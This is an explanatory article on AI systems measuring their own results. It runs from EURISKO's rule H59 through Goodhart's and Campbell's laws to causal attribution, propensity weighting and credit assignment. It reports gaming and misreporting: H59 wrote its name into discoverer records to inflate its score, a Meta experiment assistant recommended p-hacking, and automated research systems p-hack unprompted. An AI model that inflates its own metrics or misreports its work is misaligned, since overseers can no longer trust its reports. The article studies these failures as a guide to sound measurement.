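# Self-measurement by AI systems: attributing outcomes to actions, and the risks of proxy metrics

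## What it means for an AI system to measure its own results

An AI system measures its own results when it keeps the record of its own work, decides which outcomes to credit to itself, and grades how well the work went. A coding assistant does this when it edits a program and then reports that it has fixed the bug. This saves people a lot of checking, but it may leave nobody able to notice a mistake in the record, the credit or the grade. Programmers met this problem long before today's language models, and one of the clearest cases comes from EURISKO, a discovery program of the early 1980s.

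### EURISKO and rule H59

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived EURISKO in 1976. The program worked with heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try to generalise it". It applied these rules to a field's concepts to produce new concepts, which it then tested. It also applied the rules to one another, so it could produce new rules and drop bad ones. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) reports on runs in eight fields, including set theory, chip design and the design of fleets for the war game Traveller.

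Each concept and rule had its own entry with named slots. One slot, Worth, held a number between 0 and 1000. The entry for the energy gun, a Traveller weapon, started with a Worth of 500. Over tens of simulated battles, ships with energy guns kept losing because an opposing ship could carry enough armour to make the guns useless, and the gun's Worth fell to 100. A separate slot, MyWorth, tracked how useful the entry had been to the program, for instance by how little computing time it had wasted and how many changes to it had been successful. The energy gun's MyWorth fell from 500 to 400 after some unsuccessful attempts at analogy. In this case, Worth depended on who won the battles, while MyWorth came entirely from the program's own bookkeeping.

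Another slot, MyCreator, held the name of the person who had typed an entry in or the rule that had generated it. According to the journalist George Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), all these slots held Lenat's name at the start of the Traveller work, and more and more of them held the names of rules as the runs went on. Other rules could search such records for patterns, such as how the entries a particular rule had generated had fared.

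H59 was one of the first rules that EURISKO generated, and its Worth quickly reached 999. Lenat was excited, but he could not see what was so good about the rule until he monitored it closely. He found that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Credit for good discoveries must have raised a rule's Worth, and H59 collected that credit without discovering anything. In Johnson's version, the rule searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its name in their MyCreator slots. In both versions, the score rose because the rule could write to the record used to calculate it.

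Johnson said the rule had, in effect, "learned how to cheat", but neither account requires an intention to cheat. EURISKO made new rules by altering old ones and kept those whose records looked good. If an altered rule happened to write its name in the right place, its record would look very good.

Lenat found this kind of trick "particularly difficult to prevent". The rules had full access to the program's code, so they could have changed any safeguard placed there. He eventually set apart a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. Keeping it small mattered because EURISKO was meant to revise itself, and it could not improve protected code. The story depends on Lenat's own account, since Johnson seems to have heard it from him. The web page *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that the program's code has been found in public archives,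 which may let other people look for H59.

### The five parts of a self-measurement

What makes H59 instructive is how little of the measurement it touched. Five parts are worth keeping separate.

| Part | What it is | In EURISKO |
|---|---|---|
| Intended outcome | The result in the world that people want from the system | Concepts and rules of real use |
| Record of actions | What the system did, and when | Notes on which rules ran and what they created |
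| Attribution | The claim that a particular action or agent caused an outcome, or a share of it | The names of the discoverers |
| Proxy | A measurable quantity that stands in for the intended outcome | The worth of the conjectures that carry a rule's name |
| Grade | The score or verdict that a system gives to its own work | The rule's own Worth |

H59 falsified only the record of which rule had produced each conjecture. The conjectures themselves may well have been good, since other rules had found them, and neither inspecting them nor rechecking the arithmetic would have revealed a problem. Exposing H59 required finding out which rule had produced each conjecture, but the program stored that information in the slot that H59 had been filling in.

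Self-measurement in EURISKO often worked. In one run the program loosened a rule known as H12 by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version signalled much more often that it might be relevant, but it was truly relevant no more often than the original. The program compared the two counts, dropped the new version and wrote itself a warning against that kind of change. In mathematics it judged about 200 of a thousand new concepts to be interesting, and Lenat reports that human inspection later confirmed the judgment. In both cases the program's grade could be checked against something else, the count of true relevance for the new version of H12 and human inspection for the mathematical concepts.

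A proxy can also fail when every record is accurate. EURISKO's fleets won the national Traveller tournaments of 1981 and 1982, and no rule inside the program could have written those wins into the record by itself. But Lenat says the program had found loopholes in the game and few if any principles of naval design. One rule of the game cut a damaged ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so that 370 people became 100. The program therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 aboard, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat was content with this because he wanted to win the tournament. A navy that had paid for advice on real ships would have received the same designs, with the same scores, and little of use. Whether the score was a good proxy depends on what somebody wanted from the work, which can't be determined from the score alone.

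Lenat had an attribution problem too. Every twelve hours or so of machine time, he read through the results, removed rules he thought invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself the larger share of the credit for the 1981 win, "about 60/40%", and added that neither he nor the program could have won alone. The split may be fair, but it is a participant's estimate, and nobody can check it because he describes no run without his interventions.

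### A clinic, an agent and some vocabulary

EURISKO worked mostly inside a simulation, but the difficulties are easier to see in an ordinary workplace. In this invented example, a clinic loses appointments because patients don't turn up, so it puts an AI system in charge of messaging patients beforehand, answering their replies and offering new times. In one month the system messages 1,000 patients, and 800 of them attend. Its log for the month reads "800 attendances secured".

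The intended outcome here is that patients receive care, and the nearest record of that is attendance. But the front desk records attendance days after the message goes out, while a patient may reply within minutes, so day to day the system uses the number of patients who answer "confirmed" as a proxy.

This section uses some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on what it has done. An *agent* is a system that repeatedly observes a situation, acts and observes what follows. Its *policy* determines the action it takes in a given situation. A policy may be a fixed rule ("message everyone at six the evening before") or a set of probabilities ("for a new patient with a morning appointment, send a text seven times in ten and otherwise an email"). A *reward* is a number that the training procedure receives after the agent has acted.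 Training adjusts the policy so that actions that brought high rewards become more probable. The agent need not enjoy or want the reward.

The clinic's system is a *language-model agent*. It consists of a language model, which is a program trained to continue text, and ordinary software that treats some of the model's text as commands. If the model writes a command to send a message or look up a booking, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model as more text. The model produces reports on its own work in the same way as it produces commands, so it can write "message sent" or "attendance secured" whether or not either is true. The software may also keep a log of the commands it has carried out. This log is usually a better guide to what the agent did than the model's summary, but neither shows why a patient came.

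### What the grade is for

How much a wrong grade matters depends on how it is used. If the clinic's manager only reads it, a wrong 800 may lead the manager to renew a contract that doesn't deserve it, or to cut the hours of the receptionist who used to telephone people. Those mistakes are harmful, but the agent behaves the same way next month as it did this month, and anyone who doubts the figure can still check the front desk's records.

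The agent might also use grades to choose among options. Suppose it drafts five versions of a reminder, scores each for how likely it is to bring the patient in, and sends the one with the highest score. Nobody reads these scores, so a scoring mistake can directly change which reminder the agent sends. Picking the highest score also favours drafts that the scoring overrates. But if the clinic corrects the scoring, the next choice improves, because the scores have not changed the agent's underlying policy.

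Training removes that protection. Once the grade is the reward, the developer is training the agent to get more of whatever the grade counts. The reward rises by ten whether a better message brings in ten more patients or looser logging adds ten patients who never came. Training can't distinguish the two, so it makes both more frequent. Fixing the grade afterwards does not undo what the policy has already learned, and the altered policy will produce next month's log.

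EURISKO used the same kind of number for nearly all of these purposes at once. Lenat read Worth as a report, and he looked at H59 because its Worth was 999. Other things being equal, the program preferred to run the rule with the higher Worth. Its closest equivalent to training was creating and eliminating rules, and there too a rule's performance record decided whether it became permanent. A false entry in one slot could therefore mislead the person in charge and change what the program did in the same run.

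### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two social scientists writing about central banks and public programmes in the 1970s described what happens to a measure when people start to rely on it.

The British economist Charles Goodhart drew his observation from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, which they could not set directly, so they began to set targets for the quantity of money. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In a first-person account that a blog on central banking reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls noticing that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. He told a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once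 somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, identifies his *Problems of Monetary Management* in a bibliography of its research as the first reference to the law.

Goodhart says he meant his law as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on limited observation. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, records that the version most people know, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote it about examination results in 1997. Strathern's sentence is easier to remember, but Goodhart's is more useful to somebody choosing a proxy, because it concerns a relationship that held in past data. A clinic may find in last year's records that patients who replied "confirmed" nearly always came to their appointments, but nobody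 was trying to obtain that reply then. An agent that words its messages to get that reply can collect many more confirmations from people who have no firm plan to attend.

Goodhart's account also applies to self-measurement because the authorities that set a target often want to show that they have met it. To claim success, they may change their own behavior or ignore manipulation of the figure by those they regulate.

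Campbell's law comes from *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) by Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to tell whether social programmes achieve anything. He had presented a version of the paper at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

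His example from Texarkana shows both effects. Contractors there taught children who had fallen behind at school, and their pay depended on how much each pupil's test scores rose. They taught the answers to questions that would be on the final test. The scores no longer showed what the children knew, and the teaching had become worse. An outside evaluator uncovered this. When challenged, the contractors replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test, and they had achieved it.

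Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, holds that Campbell and Goodhart noticed the problem independently, Campbell first. Neither man's statement is a law like those of physics. Campbell called his evidence mostly anecdotal, and neither man said how much pressure makes a measure unreliable or how quickly that happens. Their statements also conflate several kinds of failure, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) try to separate in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Still, the two laws give a reason to be suspicious of a measure even when it has a good history, and to be more suspicious when more depends on it.

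### "800 attendances secured"

The main problem with the clinic's log is the word "secured". The log counts 800 people who came, but "secured" implies that they came because of the messages. To judge whether that is true, one must know the counterfactual, which is what the same patients would have done without a message. Many people keep their appointments unprompted, so the log would be the same whether the agent caused all 800 visits, a few dozen, or none. It would also be the same if the agent reduced attendance, which could happen if a message that makes it easy to cancel leads more people to cancel than it reminds to come.

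One would also want to know who else was contacting the patients. If the receptionist telephoned 300 of the same patients, she could claim credit for those who came as fairly as the agent could. If both keep logs this way, the attendances they claim may add up to more than the number of patients the clinic had.

The result also depends on how the 1,000 were chosen. If the agent decided whom to message, it may have picked people who reliably turn up. Campbell describes an employment office that rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help. Such a figure can look good without anyone falsifying it, and the log's line leaves out the 200 who stayed away, who may include the patients in most need of a doctor.

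The source of the attendance figure should also be stated. It might come from the front desk's list of arrivals, or the agent might have added up "confirmed" replies and labelled the total "attendance". Even an accurate count of arrivals doesn't measure whether patients received care, since a patient who waits for an hour and goes home unseen is still counted. Someone should also check whether the agent can edit the attendance list, because if it can, a list with no sign of tampering is no evidence that the agent left it alone. EURISKO's rules, for example, could edit the record of discoverers, and Lenat had to watch H59 at work before he understood its score of 999.

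## Finding out what the system's actions caused

The clinic can't observe the counterfactual, so it can only estimate it by leaving some patients without a message and counting how many of them come. The reliability of the estimate depends largely on decisions the clinic makes before the agent sends any messages.

### Decisions to make before acting

The clinic needs to fix the outcome, the unit, the time window and the comparison.

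The outcome might be whether the front desk records a patient as arriving for the appointment they held when the trial began. Because the agent offers new times, some patients will cancel a Tuesday appointment and come on Friday instead, so the clinic has to decide in advance whether that counts as attending. The unit should be the patient, because one person may get three reminders about one visit, and a count of successful messages would credit the agent with the same arrival three times. The time window should be the same length for patients with and without messages, and might close when the desk shuts on the day of the appointment.

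The comparison is easy to forget. It could be no contact from anyone, or no message from the agent while the receptionist goes on telephoning people as usual. A reminder will usually add less for patients whom she also telephones, so "the effect of the message" has no definite value until the clinic says which alternative it means. (How to share the credit with her is a separate problem.)

Someone who already has the results can nearly always find a definition that makes them look better, and an agent that writes its own report can try dozens of definitions in a minute. So the clinic should record these choices, with a date, where the agent can't edit them.

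### What to log

For each decision the software then makes an entry like this one, for an invented patient.

| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Decision 0412, patient 731 | Ties a later arrival to one decision |
| Context | Two missed visits, 9 a.m. appointment, as the record stood on Monday at 6 p.m. | Shows what the agent knew when it chose |
| Alternatives | Send a text, or send nothing | Fixes the comparison |
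| Propensity | 0.2 for a text, 0.8 for nothing | Allows the reweighting described below |
| Action | Text chosen; text delivered at 6.02 p.m. | Separates the choice from what followed |
| Predicted result | 70% chance of attending | Records a forecast before the outcome exists |
| Source of outcome | Front desk's arrivals list, read on Thursday at closing time | Shows where the outcome came from |

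Most of these fields come from systems that choose what to show visitors to a website. In *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) describe one they built at Microsoft, which stores the context, the action, the reward and the probability of the action at the moment of each decision. They had seen records go wrong on the news site MSN. Editors sometimes locked a story in place, overriding the program's choice, and typical systems recorded only the editors' version. Separate processes also updated readers' browsing histories, so the data used for learning could differ from what the program had seen when it chose. The clinic's agent could make the same mistake if it looks up "missed visits" a week later, because the figure may then include the visit whose outcome it is trying to explain.

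Outcomes also arrive at different speeds. Agarwal and colleagues found that fast clicks on clickbait articles could temporarily bias a system toward those articles, because the clicks arrived before other outcomes. To correct this, they held every outcome back for the same length of time.

When a language-model agent writes a command to text patient 731, the command doesn't come with a propensity to log, meaning the probability that the agent would make that choice. If asked afterwards, the model can give an estimate, but it may have little to do with how often the model would really make that choice. A safer method is to have the model propose a probability for each patient and let ordinary software draw a random number, use it to decide whether to send the text, and log the probability and the decision. The logged propensity is then correct even if the model had poor reasons for proposing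 it.

The predicted result is useful for checking the agent's forecasts later, but it can't replace the unmessaged patients. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) discusses a similar shortcut, testing a change on users simulated by a language model. (An A/B test randomly assigns people to one of two versions and compares the results.) Trusted evidence that the simulation is right for a new change comes from a pilot with real people, and a large enough pilot is "just an ordinary A/B test".

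### Why a before-and-after count is not attribution

Suppose 70% of patients attended in January, the clinic switched the agent on in February, and 80% attended that month. Some or all of the ten-point rise may have had other causes, such as worse weather in January or the hiring of a second receptionist.

In a commentary printed with *Implementation Science Workshop*, the physician Sunil Kripalani raises two such difficulties about a clinic for patients who use an unusually large amount of care. The clinic's staff had compared how much care patients used in the months before and after enrolling. Other changes in care during the same period, which he calls co-intervention, could have contributed to any difference. So could regression to the mean, because people chosen for a programme when they are at an extreme tend to be less extreme next time, with or without help.

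Regression to the mean can make an action with no effect appear to have a large one. Suppose every patient attends 75% of appointments whether or not they get a message, and a clinic's agent messages only those who missed their last appointment. Attendance in this group will rise from 0% before the message to 75% after it.

Randomised trials of programmes for heavy users of hospitals illustrate why a control group matters. The Camden Coalition's programme gave intensive help after discharge to adults with at least two hospital admissions in the previous six months. The review *Effectiveness of Social Needs Screening and Interventions in Clinical Settings* summarises a trial by Finkelstein and colleagues (2020) that assigned 399 patients to the programme and 401 to a control group, and found no significant effect on readmissions within 180 days. In another trial, *Patient Activation, Depressive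 Symptoms, and Self-Rated Health*, patients in both groups improved on all three measures in the title, so a before-and-after comparison of either group alone would have suggested success. The investigators acknowledge that regression to the mean may be the reason for the improvement.

### Holding patients out at random

The clinic has 2,000 patients with appointments this month. Software randomly picks 1,000 of them to get messages and sends none to the other 1,000. Attendance is 80% (800 patients) in the messaged group and 75% (750 patients) in the other group.

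The difference is 5 percentage points, so the messages caused about 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 attendances. Around 750 of the 800 would have happened anyway.

Random choice is what permits this subtraction. Patients differ in age, distance from the clinic, how ill they feel and much else that nobody has written down, but none of it can influence a random number. These differences can still fall unevenly between the groups by luck, and the standard error measures how much luck to expect:

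√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0186

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from about 1.3 to 8.7 points, or 13 to 87 attendances. If the clinic ran many such trials, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. So the manager has decent evidence that the messages helped, but little idea whether they brought in about a dozen people or more than eighty.

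The 50 is also a net figure. The messages may have brought in 70 people and prompted 20 others to cancel. Nobody can tell which patients came because of a message, so the agent has no basis for writing "attendance secured" beside any patient's name.

Patients must stay in the group the draw assigned them to. If 100 of the texts bounce, those 100 people still count as messaged. Leaving them out would compare patients who have working phones with patients in general.

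If the effect is real, the 1,000 people held out missed about 50 appointments that they would have kept with a reminder. Holding out only 200 of the 2,000 would reduce that loss to about 10, but the interval would widen to roughly 6 points either side, and an effect of 5 points would no longer be distinguishable from zero. A clinic might reasonably run the even split once, then keep a small hold-out and pool several months of results.

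### When the agent chooses whom to message

A random hold-out takes away the agent's choice of whom to contact, and the clinic may have bought the agent partly for that judgement.

Suppose 1,000 of the patients are reliable and attend 90% of the time, with or without a message. The other 1,000 are unreliable and attend 60% of the time without a message and 70% with one. The agent messages 80% of the reliable patients and 20% of the unreliable ones. Of the 1,000 patients it messages, 720 reliable and 140 unreliable ones attend, or 86%. Of the 1,000 it doesn't message, 180 reliable and 480 unreliable ones attend, or 66%. The gap is 20 points, but messaging everyone instead of no one would raise attendance by only 5 points. The agent looks four times as effective as it is because it mostly messaged patients who were likely to attend anyway.

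Reliability here is a *confounder*, something that affects both the choice of action and the outcome. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives a medical example. Among patients with kidney stones, open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. But surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had given the less invasive procedure mostly to patients with small stones, who did better under either treatment. Splitting the figures by stone size corrects for this confounder, but the method works only for confounders that somebody thought to record.

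If the agent's choices were partly random and the log holds the propensities, the clinic can correct the comparison without a list of confounders. Let *eᵢ* be the probability that patient *i* gets a message, let *mᵢ* be 1 if the patient does get one and 0 otherwise, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if the patient attends. With *n* patients, the estimates of attendance if everyone or no one had received a message are

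Everyone: (1/*n*) × Σ *mᵢyᵢ* / *eᵢ*

No one: (1/*n*) × Σ (1 − *mᵢ*)*yᵢ* / (1 − *eᵢ*)

This works because the probabilities cancel. If the draw for a single patient were repeated many times, the patient would get a message a fraction *eᵢ* of the time, each time contributing (attendance if messaged) / *eᵢ* to the sum for "everyone", and would contribute zero the rest of the time. The average contribution is *eᵢ* × (attendance if messaged) / *eᵢ*, which is just the attendance if messaged. Averaged over possible draws, the formula therefore gives the attendance that messaging everybody would have produced, however lopsided the agent's preferences were. The method is called inverse propensity weighting because each outcome is weighted by one over the probability of the action that preceded it.

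| Patients | Number | Attended | Propensity of what the agent did | Weight | Weighted attendances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, messaged | 800 | 720 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 900 |
| Unreliable, messaged | 200 | 140 | 0.2 | 5 | 700 |
| Reliable, not messaged | 200 | 180 | 0.2 | 5 | 900 |
| Unreliable, not messaged | 800 | 480 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 600 |

The messaged rows add up to 1,600 of 2,000, or 80%, and the unmessaged rows to 1,500 of 2,000, or 75%, which again gives the 5-point effect.

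That figure compares messaging everyone with messaging no one, and the agent did neither. Under its own policy 1,520 patients came, against an estimated 1,500 with no messages, so the agent caused about 20 attendances. It lost most of the messages' potential benefit by choosing recipients poorly. A small change to the formula gives an estimate for any other policy. The changed formula multiplies each outcome by the probability that the other policy would have taken the logged action, then divides by the logged propensity. For a policy of messaging all the unreliable patients and none of the reliable ones, the estimated attendance rate is (900 + 700) / 2,000, or 80%. This policy would do as well as messaging everyone, with half the messages, and the clinic can learn this without trying it.

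*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) uses the same estimator to train new policies from old logs. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that evaluating a billion policies takes as much data as 21 A/B tests, though picking the best of many noisy estimates introduces its own bias.

Bottou and colleagues tested the method on Microsoft's search engine Bing. An ad had to score above a minimum, the reserve, to appear at the top of the results page. For five weeks the system multiplied this minimum by a random number, usually between about 0.5 and 1.7, and logged the number for each of 22 million pages. The researchers used this log to estimate how other reserves would have changed the number of ads, clicks and revenue per page. Over the same period, a second slice of traffic ran with reserves about 18% lower. The estimates matched the results from that traffic "with high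 accuracy". The randomisation slightly increased the number of ads at the top of the page and made no significant difference to clicks or revenue. This is good evidence that a system can log its own randomness and learn from it with little harm to its results, at least where it makes millions of similar decisions and a single bad one does little damage.

### Small propensities and missing reasons

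The clinic has far fewer decisions than Bing, and weighting adds to the uncertainty of a small sample. If the agent draws independently for each of the 2,000 patients, the 95% interval around the recovered 5 points extends almost 10 points either way, compared with under 4 for the even random split. Comparing messaged with unmessaged patients within each group, then averaging the two differences, narrows the interval to a little over 4 points either way. This works here because the log contains only two propensities.

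If the agent instead messages unreliable patients just 1% of the time, it reaches about ten of them, and each is weighted to represent a hundred. One more or one fewer of the ten turning up moves the estimate for the whole clinic by 5 points, which is as large as the effect. In the error bound that Agarwal and colleagues give, the width depends on the smallest propensity multiplied by the number of decisions, so when the propensity falls from 20% to 1%, keeping the same width requires twenty times as many patients. If the agent never messages unreliable patients, there are no outcomes to weight. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that even unlimited data may not lead to the best policy if the logging policy never tries some actions.

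A common fix is to limit the weights. Swaminathan and Joachims cap them at a ceiling, while Bottou and colleagues set any weight above the ceiling to zero. Both methods make the estimate steadier but bias it, since some patients no longer count in full. Bottou and colleagues got consistent results by using the fifth-largest weight in the data as the ceiling, though they admit this is a slight abuse because the theory requires choosing the ceiling beforehand. They also separate the uncertainty due to having too few cases from the uncertainty due to actions the system hardly tried. Running the same experiment for longer reduces the first, but reducing the second in practice requires changing the randomisation.

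A stranger failure can occur when an agent searches for the policy with the best estimate. Suppose the clinic counts missed appointments, so lower is better. A policy that chooses only actions absent from the log matches no entries, so its estimated number of missed appointments is zero. Swaminathan and Joachims prevent this by rescaling the loss so that unmatched cases get the worst value, and they also penalize estimates with a wide spread. Checking the average weight across all decisions also catches the failure. It should be about 1, as it is in the clinic's table, but for this policy it is zero.

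The method also depends on having the true propensities. If the log records only that the agent messages half of all patients, every weight is 2 and the formula returns 86% against 66%, the same misleading gap as before. The agent doesn't have to explain its reasons, as long as the log records the probability the software actually used. But the logged propensities are wrong if anything outside the draw affects who gets a message. For example, the receptionist may delete texts to patients she knows are abroad, or the agent may reject a result and draw again. Each patient's logged propensity is then off by an unknown amount, and the analyst has to guess at confounders, as with the kidney stones. The analyst also has to guess if the agent always messages the people it judges most suitable, because every propensity is then one or zero.

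### When patients affect one another

So far we have assumed that a message to one patient does not affect any other patient. Bottou and colleagues call this the isolation assumption, and say that it holds only up to a point and should "remain under constant scrutiny". In their case, advertisers compete in the same auctions, so a change that affects one advertiser's ads also affects its rivals. They think it is probably impossible to control for both users and advertisers at once.

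Patients compete for appointment times. Suppose 775 of every 1,000 would attend without any messages. The agent offers its 1,000 patients the convenient evening slots, so 25 more of them attend, but 25 held-out patients who would have taken those slots don't. The trial shows 80% against 75%, as before, but the clinic sees 1,550 patients with or without the messages. Spillover can also hide a real benefit. If a woman who gets a message reminds her held-out husband about his appointment and he attends too, the gap shrinks.

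Neither problem is visible in the log of individual decisions, and a larger sample would not help. The clinic can track total attendance as well as the gap. It can also randomise larger units, such as households or whole surgeries, so that most of the people who affect one another get the same treatment. This leaves fewer independent units, which widens the interval. The *Hotspotters Project*, a Dutch trial for patients with problems in several areas of life, uses a version of this design in which groups start the programme at different times. Each participant first has a control period of two to eight months, which also makes regression to the mean easier to observe.

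### Stopping when the number looks good

An agent that can read its results every hour may also decide when the trial ends. Even if the messages being tested have no effect, the measured difference between the groups fluctuates by chance, so an agent that waits for a favorable difference will often see one. The usual 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single test at a sample size fixed beforehand. Testing five times at even intervals, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the risk to about 14%.

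Checking results more often makes false alarms more likely when the analyst uses ordinary p-values. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect.) *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes a simulation in which survey respondents choose at random, so the true effect is zero. The simulated analyst tests after 100 respondents and then after every ten more, up to 2,500. The false-alarm rate rises sharply with ordinary p-values but stays below 5% with a test designed for repeated checks.

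*Always Valid Inference* (2015) set out such tests for commercial experiments, and described ordinary p-values and intervals as "wholly unreliable" when people make decisions while continuously watching them. In *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) report that Adobe has put a related method into a product. It produces a sequence of intervals that hold jointly across all looks, each wider than the ordinary interval for a single look at the same data. Researchers disagree somewhat about whether Bayesian tests, which update a probability that the effect exists, need any correction. In *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain*, Deng, Lu and Chen (2016) prove that these tests remain valid under continuous monitoring when the experimenter uses a proper stopping rule. A clinic would probably find it easiest to fix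 the number of patients and look once.

### Agents that run their own experiments

Companies already let language-model agents do much of this work on live services. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents at YouTube. One proposes changes to the ranking of videos, and the other chooses which changes get a live experiment and which experiments to end. Both read and add to a shared journal of every change tried, its offline score and any live results. People supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics. For three of the seven published changes on the main surface, the confidence interval for the YouTube-wide metric includes zero. A journal that includes such inconclusive results is better evidence than a list of successes. But the second agent ranks the candidates daily and ends experiments that drop in the ranking, so which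 experiments survive depends partly on luck. The typical gain was around 0.05%, which only a service with enormous traffic could detect.

Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, gives its agent more control over the sequence of tests. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs a change to the company's shopping recommendations, reads the result of a live test on 10% of traffic against an equal control group, and designs the next change. It stops when the gains level off, the budget runs out or other measures worsen too much. Human experts screen the changes for risks to the system, but the agent judges whether they are beneficial. The main reported result is a 4.8% rise in the value of goods sold, compared with 2.7% for a change that human experts had tuned.

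The comparison with a control group is sound, and the interval for the agent's change, 2.4% to 7.3%, excludes zero. The evidence that the agent beat the experts is weaker. The interval for the experts' change is −0.2% to 5.6%, and if the two tests are independent, the interval for the difference is about −1.6 to 5.9 points. The 4.8% is also the last and highest of five results, each from a test of one or two days, in a process whose stopping point depends on its results. The paper reports "positive gains across all guardrail metrics", the measures that the change must not harm, but the intervals for all four include zero. Testing the final version again on new traffic, for a period fixed in advance, would resolve most of these problems.

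*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a narrower role, Meta's assistant for people who run experiments. The language model chooses which analyses to run, and conventional code computes every number in the reports. This guards against invented figures, but the agent can still choose a bad analysis and report a correct figure from it. In a number of sessions it recommended p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result, for instance by removing days with unfavourable readings. Some users had asked for this more or less openly: "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" Daley and colleagues observe that the analyst's time once limited such searches, and now each extra comparison takes seconds. Meta audits finished sessions for searches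 across measures or periods, exclusions made after the fact, and experiments extended after someone had seen the results.

Those users wanted a positive answer and the agent gave them one. An agent reporting on its own work may do the same without being prompted. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) cites findings that automated research systems p-hack frequently and without human direction. It also explains that the traditional safeguard, registering the analysis in advance, is weak when a language model does the measuring, because the researcher can run the model, look at the answer and revise the analysis before registering it.

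The clinic is in a better position because it doesn't yet know which of next month's patients will come. If the clinic files the plan and the number of patients before the first draw, the agent can't fit them to the results. The agent can still look for flattering patterns once the data arrive, but it would have to test any promising ones on the following month's patients.

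## Dividing credit among steps and among agents

A randomised trial can show that messaging brought in about 50 extra patients, but "messaging" covers many actions. One patient may get a text on Monday, an answer to a question on Tuesday, the offer of a later slot on Wednesday and a last reminder on Thursday, and the receptionist may phone in between. The clinic may still want to know how much each message and the receptionist's call contributed.

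Marvin Minsky described this difficulty, known as the *credit assignment problem*, in 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) explains that feedback usually arrives late, is noisy and carries little information about its causes. The survey adds that most researchers agree on the informal idea of credit, but its mathematical nature remains poorly understood.

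### Crediting a step with everything that followed

The simplest method in reinforcement learning adds up all the rewards that come after an action. This sum is the *return*, and training makes the action more probable in proportion to it. Earlier rewards don't count, because the action can't have affected them. If the clinic's reward is 1 for a visit and 0 for a missed appointment, each of the four messages gets a credit of 1 for the same visit.

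That works as a training method if the agent's choices are partly random, even though it makes no sense as an account of one patient. Suppose the Wednesday offer makes no difference. Patients who get it attend as often as those who don't, so over many patients the pushes toward offering and toward not offering cancel out. The method is therefore unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero.

The method is also very noisy, because the credit for Wednesday's offer includes the effects of Thursday's reminder, the receptionist's call and the weather. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, liken it to the fallacy of assuming that an action caused whatever followed it. An agent needs a lot of experience before the noise averages out.

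A *baseline* reduces the noise. It is the return that one would have expected before the action, and training subtracts it:

credit for the action at time *t* = *G*ₜ − *V*(*X*ₜ)

Here *G*ₜ is the return from time *t* onward, *X*ₜ is what the agent knew at that time, and *V*(*X*ₜ) is the average return in that situation.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether a patient gets a text, and 80% attend with one and 75% without. Without a baseline, sending earns an average credit of 0.80 and not sending earns 0.75, so the agent has to detect a small difference between two large numbers. If it subtracts a baseline of 0.775, the overall attendance rate, a visit counts as +0.225 and a missed appointment as −0.775. Sending now averages +0.025 and not sending −0.025. The gap is still 0.05, but the variance of the estimated effect falls by a factor of about 4.5, so the agent can estimate the effect equally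 well from fewer than a quarter as many patients. The baseline doesn't bias the estimate because the agent subtracts the same amount whichever action the coin selects.

### Separating skill from luck

An ordinary baseline uses only what the agent knew before it acted. In an example from Mesnard and colleagues, Alice plays badly in a football match, but her teammate Megan, a stranger, turns out to be excellent and scores the winning goal. Before the game Alice could only guess that her team had a 50% chance of winning, so the win looks better than expected, and training would reinforce her mistakes. A baseline that includes what she later learned about Megan's ability would put the chance of winning close to 100%, leaving Alice with almost no credit.

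Counterfactual Credit Assignment uses such *hindsight* baselines. In the clinic, a bus strike might cut expected attendance on Thursday to 40%. The agent could not have known this on Monday, and measuring against the ordinary baseline would attribute the drop to its texts. A hindsight baseline compares Thursday's actual attendance with 40% instead.

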